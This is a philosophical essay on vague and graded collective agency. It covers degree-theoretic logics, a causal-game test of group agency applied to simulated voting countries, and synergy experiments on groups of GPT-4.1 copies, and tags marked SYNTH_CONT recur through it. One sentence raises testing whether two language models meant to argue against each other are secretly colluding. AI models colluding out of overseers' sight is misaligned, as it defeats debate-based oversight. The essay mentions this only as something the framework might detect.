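The rule for "or" has a similar fault, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with hedging. If a man is on the border between tall and average height, we hesitate to call him either, but we can confidently say that he is one or the other. Yet if each description has the value 0.5, the rule also gives the hedged sentence 0.5, making it no truer than either description alone.

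### Degrees that behave like probabilities

Dorothy Edgington keeps the degrees but changes how they combine. In *Vagueness by degrees*, Edgington (1997) defends a theory in which sentences have "verities", which measure how close they are to being clearly true. Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning* that the verity of "P and Q" is the verity of P multiplied by the conditional verity of Q given P, which is the verity Q would have if we decided to count P as definitely true.

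If we decide to count stage 400 as an agent, we must also count stage 500 as one. "Stage 500 is not an agent" then has verity 0, and 0.4 × 0 is 0, so Fine's sentence is completely false. The reverse sentence, "stage 500 is an agent and stage 400 is not", should have a higher verity. If we count stage 500 as a clear agent, we rescale the stages below it, and stage 400 rises from 0.4 to 400/500, or 0.8. "Stage 400 is not an agent" then has verity 0.2, and 0.5 × 0.2 is 0.1.

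A vote gives the same results. Imagine a thousand engineers, the first of whom would call the programs an agent from stage 1 onward, the second from stage 2 onward, and so on. Then 400 of them say yes at stage 400, and 500 say yes at stage 500. Nobody says yes at stage 400 and no at stage 500, but a tenth of them say no at stage 400 and yes at stage 500.

Edgington can also explain the sorites. A sentence's unverity is 1 minus its verity. In a valid argument, the unverity of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the premises' unverities. If we read each step as denying that stage *k* is an agent while stage *k* − 1 is not, each denial has an unverity of 0.001. A thousand of them add up to 1, which allows a completely false conclusion. She compares this with the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that the book must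 contain a mistake, because the small doubts about each sentence add up.

Keefe objects that the two cases differ, because the author doesn't believe that every sentence in her book is true, while people who hear the sorites usually do believe the general premise that one small step never makes the difference. On Edgington's theory this premise has verity 0, because all thousand engineers think that some step makes the difference, so its appeal can't come from being nearly true. Edgington answers that the version of the paradox with a thousand separate steps is the basic one. But hardly anyone has thought about step 237 in particular. We accept it because we think that any change of that size is too small to matter, and this is already a reason to accept the general premise. The Łukasiewicz rules do better here, since they give the general premise a value of 0.999.

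There is also some doubt about what verities are. Decock and Douven (2017) say that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities, and try to derive both their origin and their probabilistic behaviour from how our concepts relate to one another. Edgington also denies that verities are new truth values, which *Verities and truth-values* traces to a particular conception of truth. Keefe asks why the conclusion is false if what decreases along the series isn't truth.

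### Closeness and false precision

*Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (Smith 2008) is the fullest recent defence of degrees of truth. According to a review of the book, *Nicholas JJ Smith* (Williams 2011), Smith's central argument is that a word is vague when sentences applying it to very similar things are always very similar in truth value. Stages 436 and 437 are almost exactly alike in every way that matters to agency, so if "agent" is vague, A(436) and A(437) should be almost equally true. A theory with only two truth values breaks this rule at the cutoff, where one more shared decision changes the sentence from completely false to completely true.

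Smith calls this principle closeness and, as Cobreros et al. note, replaces tolerance with it. Unlike tolerance, closeness allows a tiny difference at each stage, and a thousand tiny differences can take us from 1 to 0. Closeness describes well how the series looks to us. Epistemicists will say that it describes only our evidence, and that truth can jump from one stage to the next even though our evidence changes very little.

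Degree theories also seem too exact. If A(437) has the value 0.437, something must make it 0.437 rather than 0.436. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) quotes Keefe, who makes this complaint by asking what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. In the coupling series, weighting decisions by the money at stake would give a different figure, and there is no reason to prefer either one.

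Critics add that degree theorists have replaced one unbelievable boundary with a great many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Mark Sainsbury's remark that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", but suggests in reply that a straight line is a bad model of a circle, and a triangle isn't much better, yet a polygon with enough sides is very close. Perhaps exact degrees are similarly useful for modelling vagueness, even though vague terms have no sharp boundaries.

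We would then need to know which parts of the model to take seriously. A cautious degree theorist might say that only the order of the values is real, so that A(500) is truer than A(499) but not by any particular amount. However, this gives up the solution to the paradox, because the explanation of tolerance depends on the size of the differences between values. In Gödel logic, a rival system where only the order matters, a conditional whose second part is less true than its first takes the value of the second part. "If A(500), then A(499)" has the value 0.499, and "if A(10), then A(9)" has the value 0.009. Steps that all seem equally compelling would range from almost true to almost false.

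Smith accepts that many assignments of degrees are acceptable and none is uniquely correct, so A(437) might be true to degree 0.437 on one and 0.41 on another. He borrows the idea of many acceptable interpretations from supervaluationism, but he keeps degrees because they let each interpretation rise smoothly, whereas each of the supervaluationist's precisifications jumps from false to true.

Williams finds the theory stable and attractive but doesn't accept it, mainly because it allows half-true contradictions. On Smith's view, someone who knows a sentence's degree of truth should be confident in it to exactly that degree. An engineer who knows that A(500) has the value 0.5 should therefore be 50 per cent confident that the programs both are and are not an agent. Yet Smith defines valid reasoning so that anything follows from this contradiction, which suggests that the engineer should reject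 it outright. Williams recommends a different sort of degree, which measures how many precisifications make a sentence true. With the 400 cutoffs from 301 to 700 counted equally, "stage 400 is an agent" gets 0.25, "stage 500 is an agent" gets 0.5, and every contradiction gets 0. This keeps degrees and drops the rules that Fine attacked, but each precisification again has a sharp jump between one stage and the next.

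### "Bent", "conscious" and "agentic"

A gradualist about agency can avoid partial truth by treating "agent" like "bent". Linguists call "bent", "wet" and "dirty" minimum-standard adjectives because they apply to anything that has at least some of the relevant feature. "Straight" and "dry" are maximum-standard adjectives, and "tall" has a standard that varies with the comparison. *Scale structure* (Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht 2008), a study of how people process the first two types, treats all such adjectives as assigning a degree to an object. The types differ in the degree an object needs for the adjective to apply.

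In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue that "conscious" sometimes works as a minimum-standard adjective. They consider whether expressions such as "more conscious than" and "slightly conscious" make sense. Their opponents say that they don't when "conscious" means having experiences. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, for example, allows that a patient can be only partly awake but maintains that there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake. Lee and Mankowitz point out that each side has to explain why some competent speakers seem confused about the word.

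The tests give mixed results for agency. "Agent" is a noun, so "more agent than" is ungrammatical, though we can say that one group is "more of an agent" than another. "Slightly an agent" sounds odd. "Agentic", an adjective now common among software engineers, passes the tests, since "more agentic than" and "slightly agentic" both sound natural. But the comparative form of a minimum-standard adjective should also imply the plain form. If one rod is more bent than another, the first is bent. It seems that this year's chatbot could be more agentic than last year's without being agentic, just as a child can be taller than her brother without being tall.

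Even if "agentic" did have a minimum standard, "agent" might not, because facts about an adjective don't determine when a related noun applies. For example, two forty-year-olds can both be at least slightly childish, one more than the other, without either being a child.

If any amount of the relevant feature were enough, thermostats would be agents. A thermostat detects the temperature and acts to bring it back to a set point, which looks like representing and pursuing a goal to a very small degree. Some philosophers accept that thermostats are agents, but most people who deny it mean that a thermostat has too little goal-directed behaviour, not that it has none. Under a minimum standard, the programs in the coupling series would together be an agent from stage 1.

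The word "agent" might instead require a lot of the feature but not all of it. Vayrynen (2026), in *High Standards*, argues that "rational" and "good" work this way, against philosophers who think the words strictly apply only to the perfectly rational or perfectly good. A high standard would exclude thermostats but still include companies with some disorganised departments. It would leave "agent" vague, though, unless something fixed exactly how high the standard is.

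### Gradual accounts of AI agency

Several philosophers have proposed gradual accounts of agency for AI systems. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) proposes a scale with separate levels of "partial agency" between a narrow view of agency and a broad one. On the narrow view, which he takes from Donald Davidson, an agent must act intentionally, for reasons, and its beliefs and desires must cause the action in the right way. On the broad view, an agent only has to be distinct from its surroundings and regulate its interactions with them according to its own goals, so a single living cell can qualify. Longin thinks the narrow view excludes all the AI systems he considers, while the broad view includes all of them. One level on his scale would require a system to track what others' actions are aimed at, as young children seem to do before they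 fully understand beliefs.

Partial agency on Longin's scale doesn't involve partial truth. A system that meets the conditions for the second level but not the third is fully a second-level agent, just as a judo student with an orange belt fully has that belt. The levels help us describe very different systems, but they don't remove borderline cases, because a system can be a borderline case of tracking others' aims or of having its own goals. A series like the coupling series could therefore lead up to each level.

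In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system's agency is its profile across all five. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score low on efficacy but high on the other four, and they are still agents.

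Dung also says that something is not an agent at all when it falls below the minimum on every dimension. Since he thinks the other four dimensions require some goal-directedness, this amounts to lacking even minimal goal-directedness. Bacteria meet this minimum standard for being an agent because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A table doesn't, and neither does a pocket calculator, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

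He accepts that some cases will probably be borderline. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states "in many different kinds of situation", and if attributing goals to it helps us predict or understand it. Borderline cases can arise because both conditions come in degrees. A thermostat holds its temperature through frost, sunshine and open windows, but it is unclear whether these are enough different kinds of situation. The lower standard still leaves borderline cases, but they are now simple devices rather than loosely organised groups.

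Gradual accounts also have to choose which features to measure. A retailer with two hundred warehouses isn't more of an agent than one with twenty just because it is larger. *Degrees of Consciousness* explains what makes a graded property count as degrees of consciousness, and argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is correct. The correct theory of agency presumably determines which features count towards degrees of agency, and whether the numerical scores that researchers give to voting systems measure those degrees.

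### Groups that no single number can rank

Even if we choose the right features, there may be no single degree of agency. Suppose a mountain rescue team acts directly on the world but plans only a few hours ahead, while the trustees of a pension fund plan for decades but can act only through outside managers. We score both groups out of 10 on Dung's dimensions, then imagine that the trustees get slightly better at planning.

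| Group | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue team | 8 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Trustees | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Improved trustees | 8 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Dung says that one system has higher agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By this rule, neither the rescue team nor the trustees have higher agency than the other. Suppose we gave each group a single number, with higher numbers for higher agency and equal numbers when neither group ranks above the other. The team and the original trustees would get equal numbers, and the improved trustees would get a higher number than both because they rank above the original trustees. But the improved trustees don't rank above the rescue team, which still leads on efficacy, so single numbers can't fit all three comparisons.

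We could weight the scores and add them up, but different weights would put different groups first. Sometimes our purpose determines which dimension matters most. Someone who wants to know which group could cause sudden damage, for example, will care mostly about efficacy. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*, notes that standard linguistic theories give a gradable adjective one scale in each context, and Dung likewise allows that "higher agency" may refer to one dimension that the speaker has in mind. When no purpose singles out a dimension or a set of weights, the question of how much agency a group has overall has no answer.

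"It is an agent" can still be completely true of both the rescue team and the trustees. The difficulty affects degrees of truth only when the groups are borderline, like the charities that share goals and the fishing crews that share information. Any two numbers between 0 and 1 are either equal or one is larger. A degree theorist who uses them must therefore say that "the charities are an agent" is truer than "the crews are an agent", less true, or exactly as true, and the features of the two groups don't seem to support any of these. Logicians can avoid this by replacing the numbers with values that don't all have to fall in a single order, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Both sentences could then be partly true without one being truer or the two being equally true, but a single figure such as 0.437 would no longer measure how true either sentence is.

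## What measures of collective agency show about borderline groups

Some researchers score collective agency by how well we can predict a group's behaviour if we assume that it is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea, which is close to Dennett's, into a mathematical test and applies it to simulated countries, with results such as 88.6 per cent. Such a figure measures how well the assumption predicts behaviour, which need not be the degree to which a borderline group is an agent, or the degree to which it is true that it is one.

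### Agents in a causal game

A causal game is a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities, which measure how well each player does. Arrows run from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues add a second layer containing the rule behind each variable. For a decision, the rule is the player's policy. Policies can respond to one another. For example, two friends might each rather go out together than alone, but one prefers opera and the other football. A solution is a set of policies in which each fits the others. This game has three solutions: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time.

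An agent, on this account, is a variable that responds rationally to a utility function. To test for one, we choose a utility function and a notion of rationality, which together determine the policies a rational player could adopt in each possible setting of the rest of the game. The variable is an agent if the policy it would adopt in each setting is one of these. The main notion of rationality in the paper is best response, which allows only the policies with the highest expected utility given what everything else is doing. The test includes settings that never arise, so to know whether a thermostat responds rationally to the goal of a warm room, we would have to know what it would do if its switch cooled the room instead.

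Everything passes this test if we can choose any utility function we like. Suppose a stone gets five units of utility whatever happens. Rolling downhill is then a best response, because nothing else would have given it more. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a constant utility never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real prediction. They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy also differs between at least two settings. This excludes the stone, but a machine that changed its policy senselessly between settings would still pass with a constant utility, so we need some further reason to reject constant utilities.

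### When one agent can stand in for many

Suppose we have a detailed model of many agents and a simple model with only one. We first match the variables of the simple model to variables in the detailed one. We then need a way to translate outcomes, which we can call τ, and a way to translate interventions, called ω. An intervention is a change to one of the rules, such as a new payoff. The simple model is faithful if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers, these two procedures give the same probabilities:

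1. Make the change *y* in the detailed model and translate the outcome with τ.
2. Translate *y* with ω and make the resulting change in the simple model.

They must also agree when nobody intervenes. A group is a collective agent if some faithful simple model represents it as a single agent.

The paper's main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to get a high prediction and the critic to make an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

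Suppose the left button turns on a green light 20 per cent of the time and the right button 70 per cent of the time. The system gets a reward 90 per cent of the time when the light is on and 10 per cent when it is off. The critic predicts an average reward of 0.26 for the left button and 0.66 for the right, so the actor presses the right one. A single agent that wanted the reward would do the same. If we swap the two reward rates, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor and the single agent both switch to the left button. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor's choice matches the single agent's under every such change. This explains why the system has an incentive to influence the light, even though a standard test for single agents suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

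The proof assumes a perfect critic. If the critic slightly overrated the right-hand button, the actor would press it even when the left-hand one was slightly better, and the one-agent model would no longer be faithful. In a series of better and better critics, only the perfect one would make the model faithful. We could make the model faithful again by giving the single agent a slight preference for the right-hand button, but then we would be choosing the goal to fit the behaviour.

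The exact definition also gives sharp answers in the coupling series, but the answers depend on what the simple model covers. A model can leave variables out, as the one-agent model leaves out the critic. A model that covers only the first kind of decision the programs share could be faithful from stage 1, while a model that covers all thousand kinds would presumably become faithful only at stage 1,000. Both cutoffs are far from the stages where people hesitate.

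Sharing a goal isn't always enough to make two players a collective agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each makes the best response to the other, they can both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so a model that treats the pair as one agent isn't faithful to their behavior. But if each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both pick 1 and the model is faithful. Jørgensen and colleagues also allow weaker standards of rationality, on which an agent only has to come close to its best option, so a group could fail the strict standard but meet a weaker one.

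### Five countries and three voting rules

Few real groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close a group comes. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The number *a* reflects how much the citizen gains from pollution, *b* how quickly the gains run out, and *d* how much world pollution bothers them. These numbers differ from person to person. The researchers then lower *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and work out the pollution levels at which the five countries settle.

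The simple model replaces the citizens with five agents, one for each country, whose utilities have the same form. A neural network learns from 1,000 simulated interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences alter the countries' preferences. The researchers test the model on 500 new interventions and compare it with a baseline that always predicts that pollution will stay at its levels from before any intervention.

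The paper tests three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting each citizen's best option, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly drawn citizen decides for each country.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Reduction in error |
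|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Each error is the average gap between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries. Treating the countries as agents removes most of the error under the first two rules but makes predictions worse under a random dictator.

### What the percentages measure

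Countries that use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule are agents by the exact definition, because they always maximise the sum of their citizens' utilities, which has the same form as each citizen's utility. The missing 5 per cent is therefore due to the neural network's error, not a lack of agency. The network's error may also explain some of the missing 11.4 per cent under median voting.

The random dictator result is also a poor guide to agency. The model fails because it has to predict the outcome without knowing who the dictator will be. Once a citizen has been drawn, the country does exactly what that citizen wants, so it behaves like an agent with the dictator's goals. It may not be much of a *group* agent, since one person makes the decision.

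The scores also depend on the baseline. Against a better baseline with an error of 0.3, the same predictions for median voting would score only 53 per cent, although the countries would behave as before. The choice of interventions matters too. The researchers lowered *a* by at most 0.1 from starting values between 0.35 and 0.65, and larger changes might have produced a different score.

The choice of possible goals also matters. With median voting, a utility of the chosen form may not fit the country's behaviour. We could get a perfect fit by saying that the country wants to pollute exactly as much as the median voter chooses. But this is like saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is, because we would have to work out the vote before we knew what the country wanted.

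Finally, the countries vote on only one issue. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that median votes on connected issues can contradict each other, though they find that the median method performs reasonably well overall. Suppose three citizens vote on a budget:

| | Revenue | Spending | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Citizen 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
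| Citizen 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Median | 10 | 6 | 3 |

The country's budget figures don't add up, even though each citizen's do. Revenue of 10 and spending of 6 would leave a surplus of 4, which is not the balance the vote produced. A country could therefore look like an agent when its citizens vote on pollution and much less like one when they vote on the budget.

### How each theory of vagueness could use the score

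The exact definition has no borderline cases once we fix the models and translations, because a one-agent model either matches in every case or doesn't. The approximate version gives a score but sets no threshold for counting a group as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues think the right way to measure closeness depends on context.

An epistemicist can know that countries have a median voting score of 88.6 per cent without knowing whether they are agents, since she doesn't know the minimum score an agent needs. More simulations would make the score more precise but wouldn't help her find the cutoff. She also has no reason to be 88.6 per cent confident that countries are agents. If she thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be any whole number from 50 to 99, she should be 78 per cent confident, because 39 of those 50 numbers are below 88.6.

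A supervaluationist can treat both the threshold and the baseline used for scoring as unsettled. Suppose every threshold from 60 to 80 per cent is acceptable. The countries meet all of these thresholds with the original baseline but none with the better one. If both baselines are acceptable, "these countries are agents" is neither true nor false.

A degree theorist needs a rule for turning scores into degrees of truth. If the degree of truth of "this group is an agent" rises steadily from 0 at a score of 50 per cent to 1 at 90 per cent, a score of 88.6 per cent gives 0.965. If it rises from 0 at 80 per cent to 1 at 100 per cent, the same score gives 0.43. The experiment provides no reason to prefer either rule.

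She can't avoid the problem by using the score as the degree of truth. "This country is an agent" would then be only 95 per cent true under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, even though the country meets the exact definition. Under a random dictator, the sentence's degree of truth would be negative, which is impossible. The score measures how much better one set of predictions is than another. Similarly, a new weather model that reduces forecasting errors by 88.6 per cent doesn't make it 88.6 per cent true that it is raining.

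### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on choices like these, which they call a frame of reference. They start from four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that we can't check any of these without first making a choice:

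- **Boundary.** When someone feels their way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr.
- **Source of action.** We have to decide which variables to include in our causal model, and a system can look like an agent in one model but not in another.
- **Goals.** A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
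- **Adaptation.** A program that always gives the same answer to the same question is adaptive if any change in its answers counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Agency could depend on a frame without being vague. The standard for "tall" varies with the comparison, and similarly, a set of programs could clearly be an agent in one frame and clearly not be one in another. But if a frame requires "meaningful" adaptation without defining it exactly, there will still be borderline cases within that frame. Abel and colleagues treat agency as all-or-nothing but say someone could develop a graded version.

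Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is harder to accept. Their examples show that we have to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good. For example, we learn nothing about a rock by supposing that it wants to convince us it is a rock. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well these help us predict or explain behaviour. They leave open which principles are defensible, and they don't formally prove their main claim. If such a principle ruled out most frames but left several, a supervaluationist could use the remaining ones as precisifications.

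### Tests on groups of language models

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework on groups of language models, for instance to check whether two models that are supposed to argue against each other are secretly working together. They don't run such a test. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, does experiment on groups of models, but he measures synergy, which is information that a group's members provide only jointly. For example, if a light is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise, we can work out whether it's on from both switches but learn nothing about it from either alone.

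In Riedl's main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to play different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents got only the instructions. In the second, each agent also got a personality. In the third, each agent got a personality and was told to think about what the other agents might do.

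One of Riedl's tests takes the information that the group's current error provides about its next error, and subtracts the information that each member's guess provides on its own. After a correction for bias, the typical result was above zero in all three conditions, with *p*-values of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.02. But only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a significant result on their own, which is fewer than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The strong evidence comes from combining all the groups, so the test is better at detecting synergy across many groups than at classifying any one of them.

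Another test measures how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error. The result was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive only in the third, where agents had been told to think about one another (*p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Agents in that condition also differed most consistently from one another. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". Yet groups in all three conditions solved the task about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several members share) predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better.

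The groups with the basic instructions show that synergy is not the same as agency, because they had plenty of synergy but little coordination. The light and its two switches also have synergy, and nobody would call them an agent. Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking and can arise in very simple systems.

A clear group agent can also score badly. At stage 1,000 of the coupling series, all twenty programs act on the same record. Suppose the group's current choice provides one bit of information about its next choice. Because all the programs choose alike, each program's choice provides one bit too. The first test subtracts the programs' twenty bits from the group's one and gives −19. The score is low because the programs are so well coordinated. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that perfectly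 synchronized parts provide only redundant information, and they propose synergy as a criterion for emergence, not for agency.

Riedl and Rosas also say that their theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, what outcome to predict and over what period, or how to measure redundancy. These are the kinds of choices that Abel and colleagues describe, but they don't always change the answer. The number-guessing results held for three different outcomes and two measures of redundancy. A finding that holds under every reasonable choice is more like a determinate truth than a finding that depends on a single choice.

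Other researchers test whether groups of models are more capable than their members. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted 2,158 very hard questions on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The discussions reached the right answer 0.14 per cent of the time, while two leading models working alone scored 7.0 and 15.7 per cent. The main reason was that 98.4 per cent of the posts got no comments. In an easier task, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one, but 35 of the 50 threads got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies in the other threads continued the count correctly.

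A group's agency doesn't depend on whether it outperforms its members. A company can be an agent even if it makes worse decisions than its best employee would, and the average of a crowd's guesses may beat every individual guess even though the crowd has no aims. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a single model may repeatedly fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and the same could be true of a group. The lack of replies on MoltBook is better evidence against group agency than the wrong answers are, because agents that hardly ever respond to one another produce little behaviour that a shared aim could explain.

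## Whether the indeterminacy lies in the word or in the group

An engineer could have every score for the programs at stage 500 and still not know whether they form an agent. Supervaluationists attribute this to the word "agent" having no exact meaning. Other philosophers think the world itself can be indeterminate. If they are right, whether a group is an agent could be unsettled even if all our words were perfectly precise.

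### Several candidate worlds

Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, describe a foetus called Fred who is midway through his development. They suppose it is indeterminate whether he has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, he either is a person or is not, and the world doesn't settle which. They call this metaphysical indeterminacy, and they don't give Fred a special property of half-personhood.

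To reason about such cases, they use candidate worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, with every claim either true or false. If nothing in the world were indeterminate, exactly one candidate would match it. When something in the world is indeterminate, several candidates remain, and none of them is determinately wrong. A claim is determinately true when it is true in all the remaining candidates.

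In the coupling series there might be 400 candidate worlds. They all contain the same messages and stock orders, but agency begins at stage 301 in one, at stage 302 in the next, and so on up to stage 700. The 400 precisifications were meanings of one word in a single world, whereas here the word has one meaning and the world could be any of the 400 candidates. The two theories also differ about truth, because Barnes and Williams hold that exactly one candidate is correct, though it is unsettled which.

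| Theory | What is open at stage 500 | "Stage 500 is an agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Nothing, but we don't know the cutoff | True or false |
| Supervaluationism | What "agent" means | Neither |
| Metaphysical indeterminacy | Which candidate world is correct | True or false, but unsettled which |

An epistemicist may suspect that this is just a hidden cutoff. Barnes and Williams would answer that there is no settled fact here that the engineer fails to know. We couldn't tell by observation which view is right, since both imply that the sentence is true or false and that nobody can say which.

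Barnes and Williams think metaphysical indeterminacy can't be explained in simpler terms. They point out that young children can recognise unclear cases without a theory of what makes them unclear. They argue that we therefore have a general notion of indefiniteness, and can understand the suggestion that it sometimes comes from the world. They are defending only the claim that the idea makes sense, and they accept that someone could understand it and still think it never applies.

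Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, treats vagueness as a narrower topic than indeterminacy. For instance, it might be indeterminate whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, although no sorites series is involved. Barnes and Williams, in *Response to Eklund*, suggest that we could explain borderline cases first and hope that a solution to the sorites follows. Their model gives the same answer for the coupling series as supervaluationism, with candidate worlds in place of precisifications.

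*Indeterminacy in the World* takes a different approach, based on the relation between a general property, such as red, and a more specific one, such as scarlet. Its example is Mount Everest, whose boundary seems vague. On this approach, the mountain could have a boundary without having any one exact boundary. This suits a company that is clearly an agent but has no exact list of members. It is harder to apply to stage 500, where the general property of being an agent is in doubt.

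### Whether agency is a basic feature of the world

Suppose we make "agent" precise by stipulating that a group is an agent if it settles at least half of its decisions through a common record. The programs at stage 500 then count as an agent. Whether they are *really* an agent can still be unsettled only if being an agent is more than being organised in a certain way.

In *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, Williams (2007) shows why this question matters with the example of a uranium atom partway through radioactive decay. If being uranium just means consisting of particles in a suitable arrangement, we can attribute the vagueness to the word "uranium". But if being uranium is a basic feature of reality, like the features of the smallest particles, its boundary doesn't depend on our words. In that case, either nature contains a sharp cutoff that nothing explains, or some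 cases are unsettled in the world itself.

The same choice arises for agency. Dennett explains agency by how well we can predict a system, List and Pettit by rational organisation, and Lewis-Martin by processes that sustain one another. None of these accounts needs agency to be a further basic feature of the world, so on all three the simplest view is that the doubt about stage 500 comes from the word. Someone who thinks agency is a basic feature, and who rejects an unexplained cutoff, has a much better reason to accept metaphysical indeterminacy.

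### Evans's argument about identity

The best-known argument against vagueness in the world is a single page long. Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, supposes that it is indeterminate whether A and B are the same thing, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. A has the property of being indeterminately identical to B.
2. B doesn't have that property, because B is determinately identical to itself.
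3. If A and B were the same thing, they would have the same properties.
4. Therefore, A and B are not the same thing.

Evans's argument concerns identity, but "the programs are an agent" attributes a property to a group, so there is no second object to contrast with the first. Williams quotes Harold Noonan's view that, even if Evans is right, there can be vague objects as long as each is determinately distinct from everything else.

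Williams thinks the two issues are more closely connected than this. Suppose facts are things in their own right, and it is unsettled whether the programs are an agent. Then it is also unsettled whether the fact that they are an agent exists. If that fact exists, the set of everything that isn't a set differs from the same set minus the fact, and if it doesn't, they are the same set. So it is unsettled whether they are identical.

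Many philosophers would reject the first step, since they don't count facts as extra things. Williams accepts it for the sake of argument but thinks Evans's reasoning fails. The number of planets might not have been eight, but this is because "the number of planets" could have picked out a different number, not because any number is only contingently eight. Similarly, if the world is unsettled, a name might not pick out one determinate thing, even if speakers have done everything they can to fix what it refers to. Line 1 would then not follow. Evans's argument therefore gives little reason to deny that agency is vague.

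### Groups that depend on what people think

Richardson (2024), in *Social Construction and Indeterminacy*, argues that the social world has a source of indeterminacy that atoms lack, because clubs and courts, unlike uranium, would not exist without us. Suppose the members of a philosophy club decide that anyone who has taken a philosophy class belongs to it. Ana has taken only a course on logic for programmers, and it is indeterminate whether that is a philosophy class. Since having taken a philosophy class is what makes someone a member, Richardson concludes that it is indeterminate whether Ana is a member.

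He thinks the indeterminacy starts in people's judgments but ends up in the world, because those judgments create the conditions for membership. Unlike the indeterminacy that Barnes and Williams describe, it isn't basic. It depends on facts about what the members decided, which could all be determinate.

A supervaluationist can reply that we only need to sharpen "member" and "philosophy class" together. Richardson objects that this connects the truth of two sentences but leaves out that Ana's status *depends* on the club's decision. The objection isn't decisive, because a supervaluationist can accept the dependence too. On every way of sharpening "philosophy class", people are members because they have taken one.

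Richardson argues against epistemicists by pointing to incomplete definitions. Suppose a rule admits anyone who has most of the features of a typical member, and excludes anyone who has most of the features of a typical outsider. The rule doesn't cover a person who meets neither condition, so there seems to be no hidden answer for us to be ignorant of. An epistemicist could say that this is a gap with sharp edges, not vagueness. Richardson replies that it is controversial whether vagueness requires blurred edges, and that a gap is enough for indeterminacy either way.

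*Three sources of social indeterminacy* (Brännmark, 2023) describes how such cases arise in practice. Communities are untidy, so people inside and outside an organisation may disagree about what it is. Scientologists call Scientology a church, some governments call it a sect, and other people call it a business. Agreements are also often incomplete. Two villages might agree about who owns the fields on each side of a forest without ever discussing the forest. Finally, people often classify by similarity instead of by rules, as when they defer to someone who looks and sounds like their idea of an authority.

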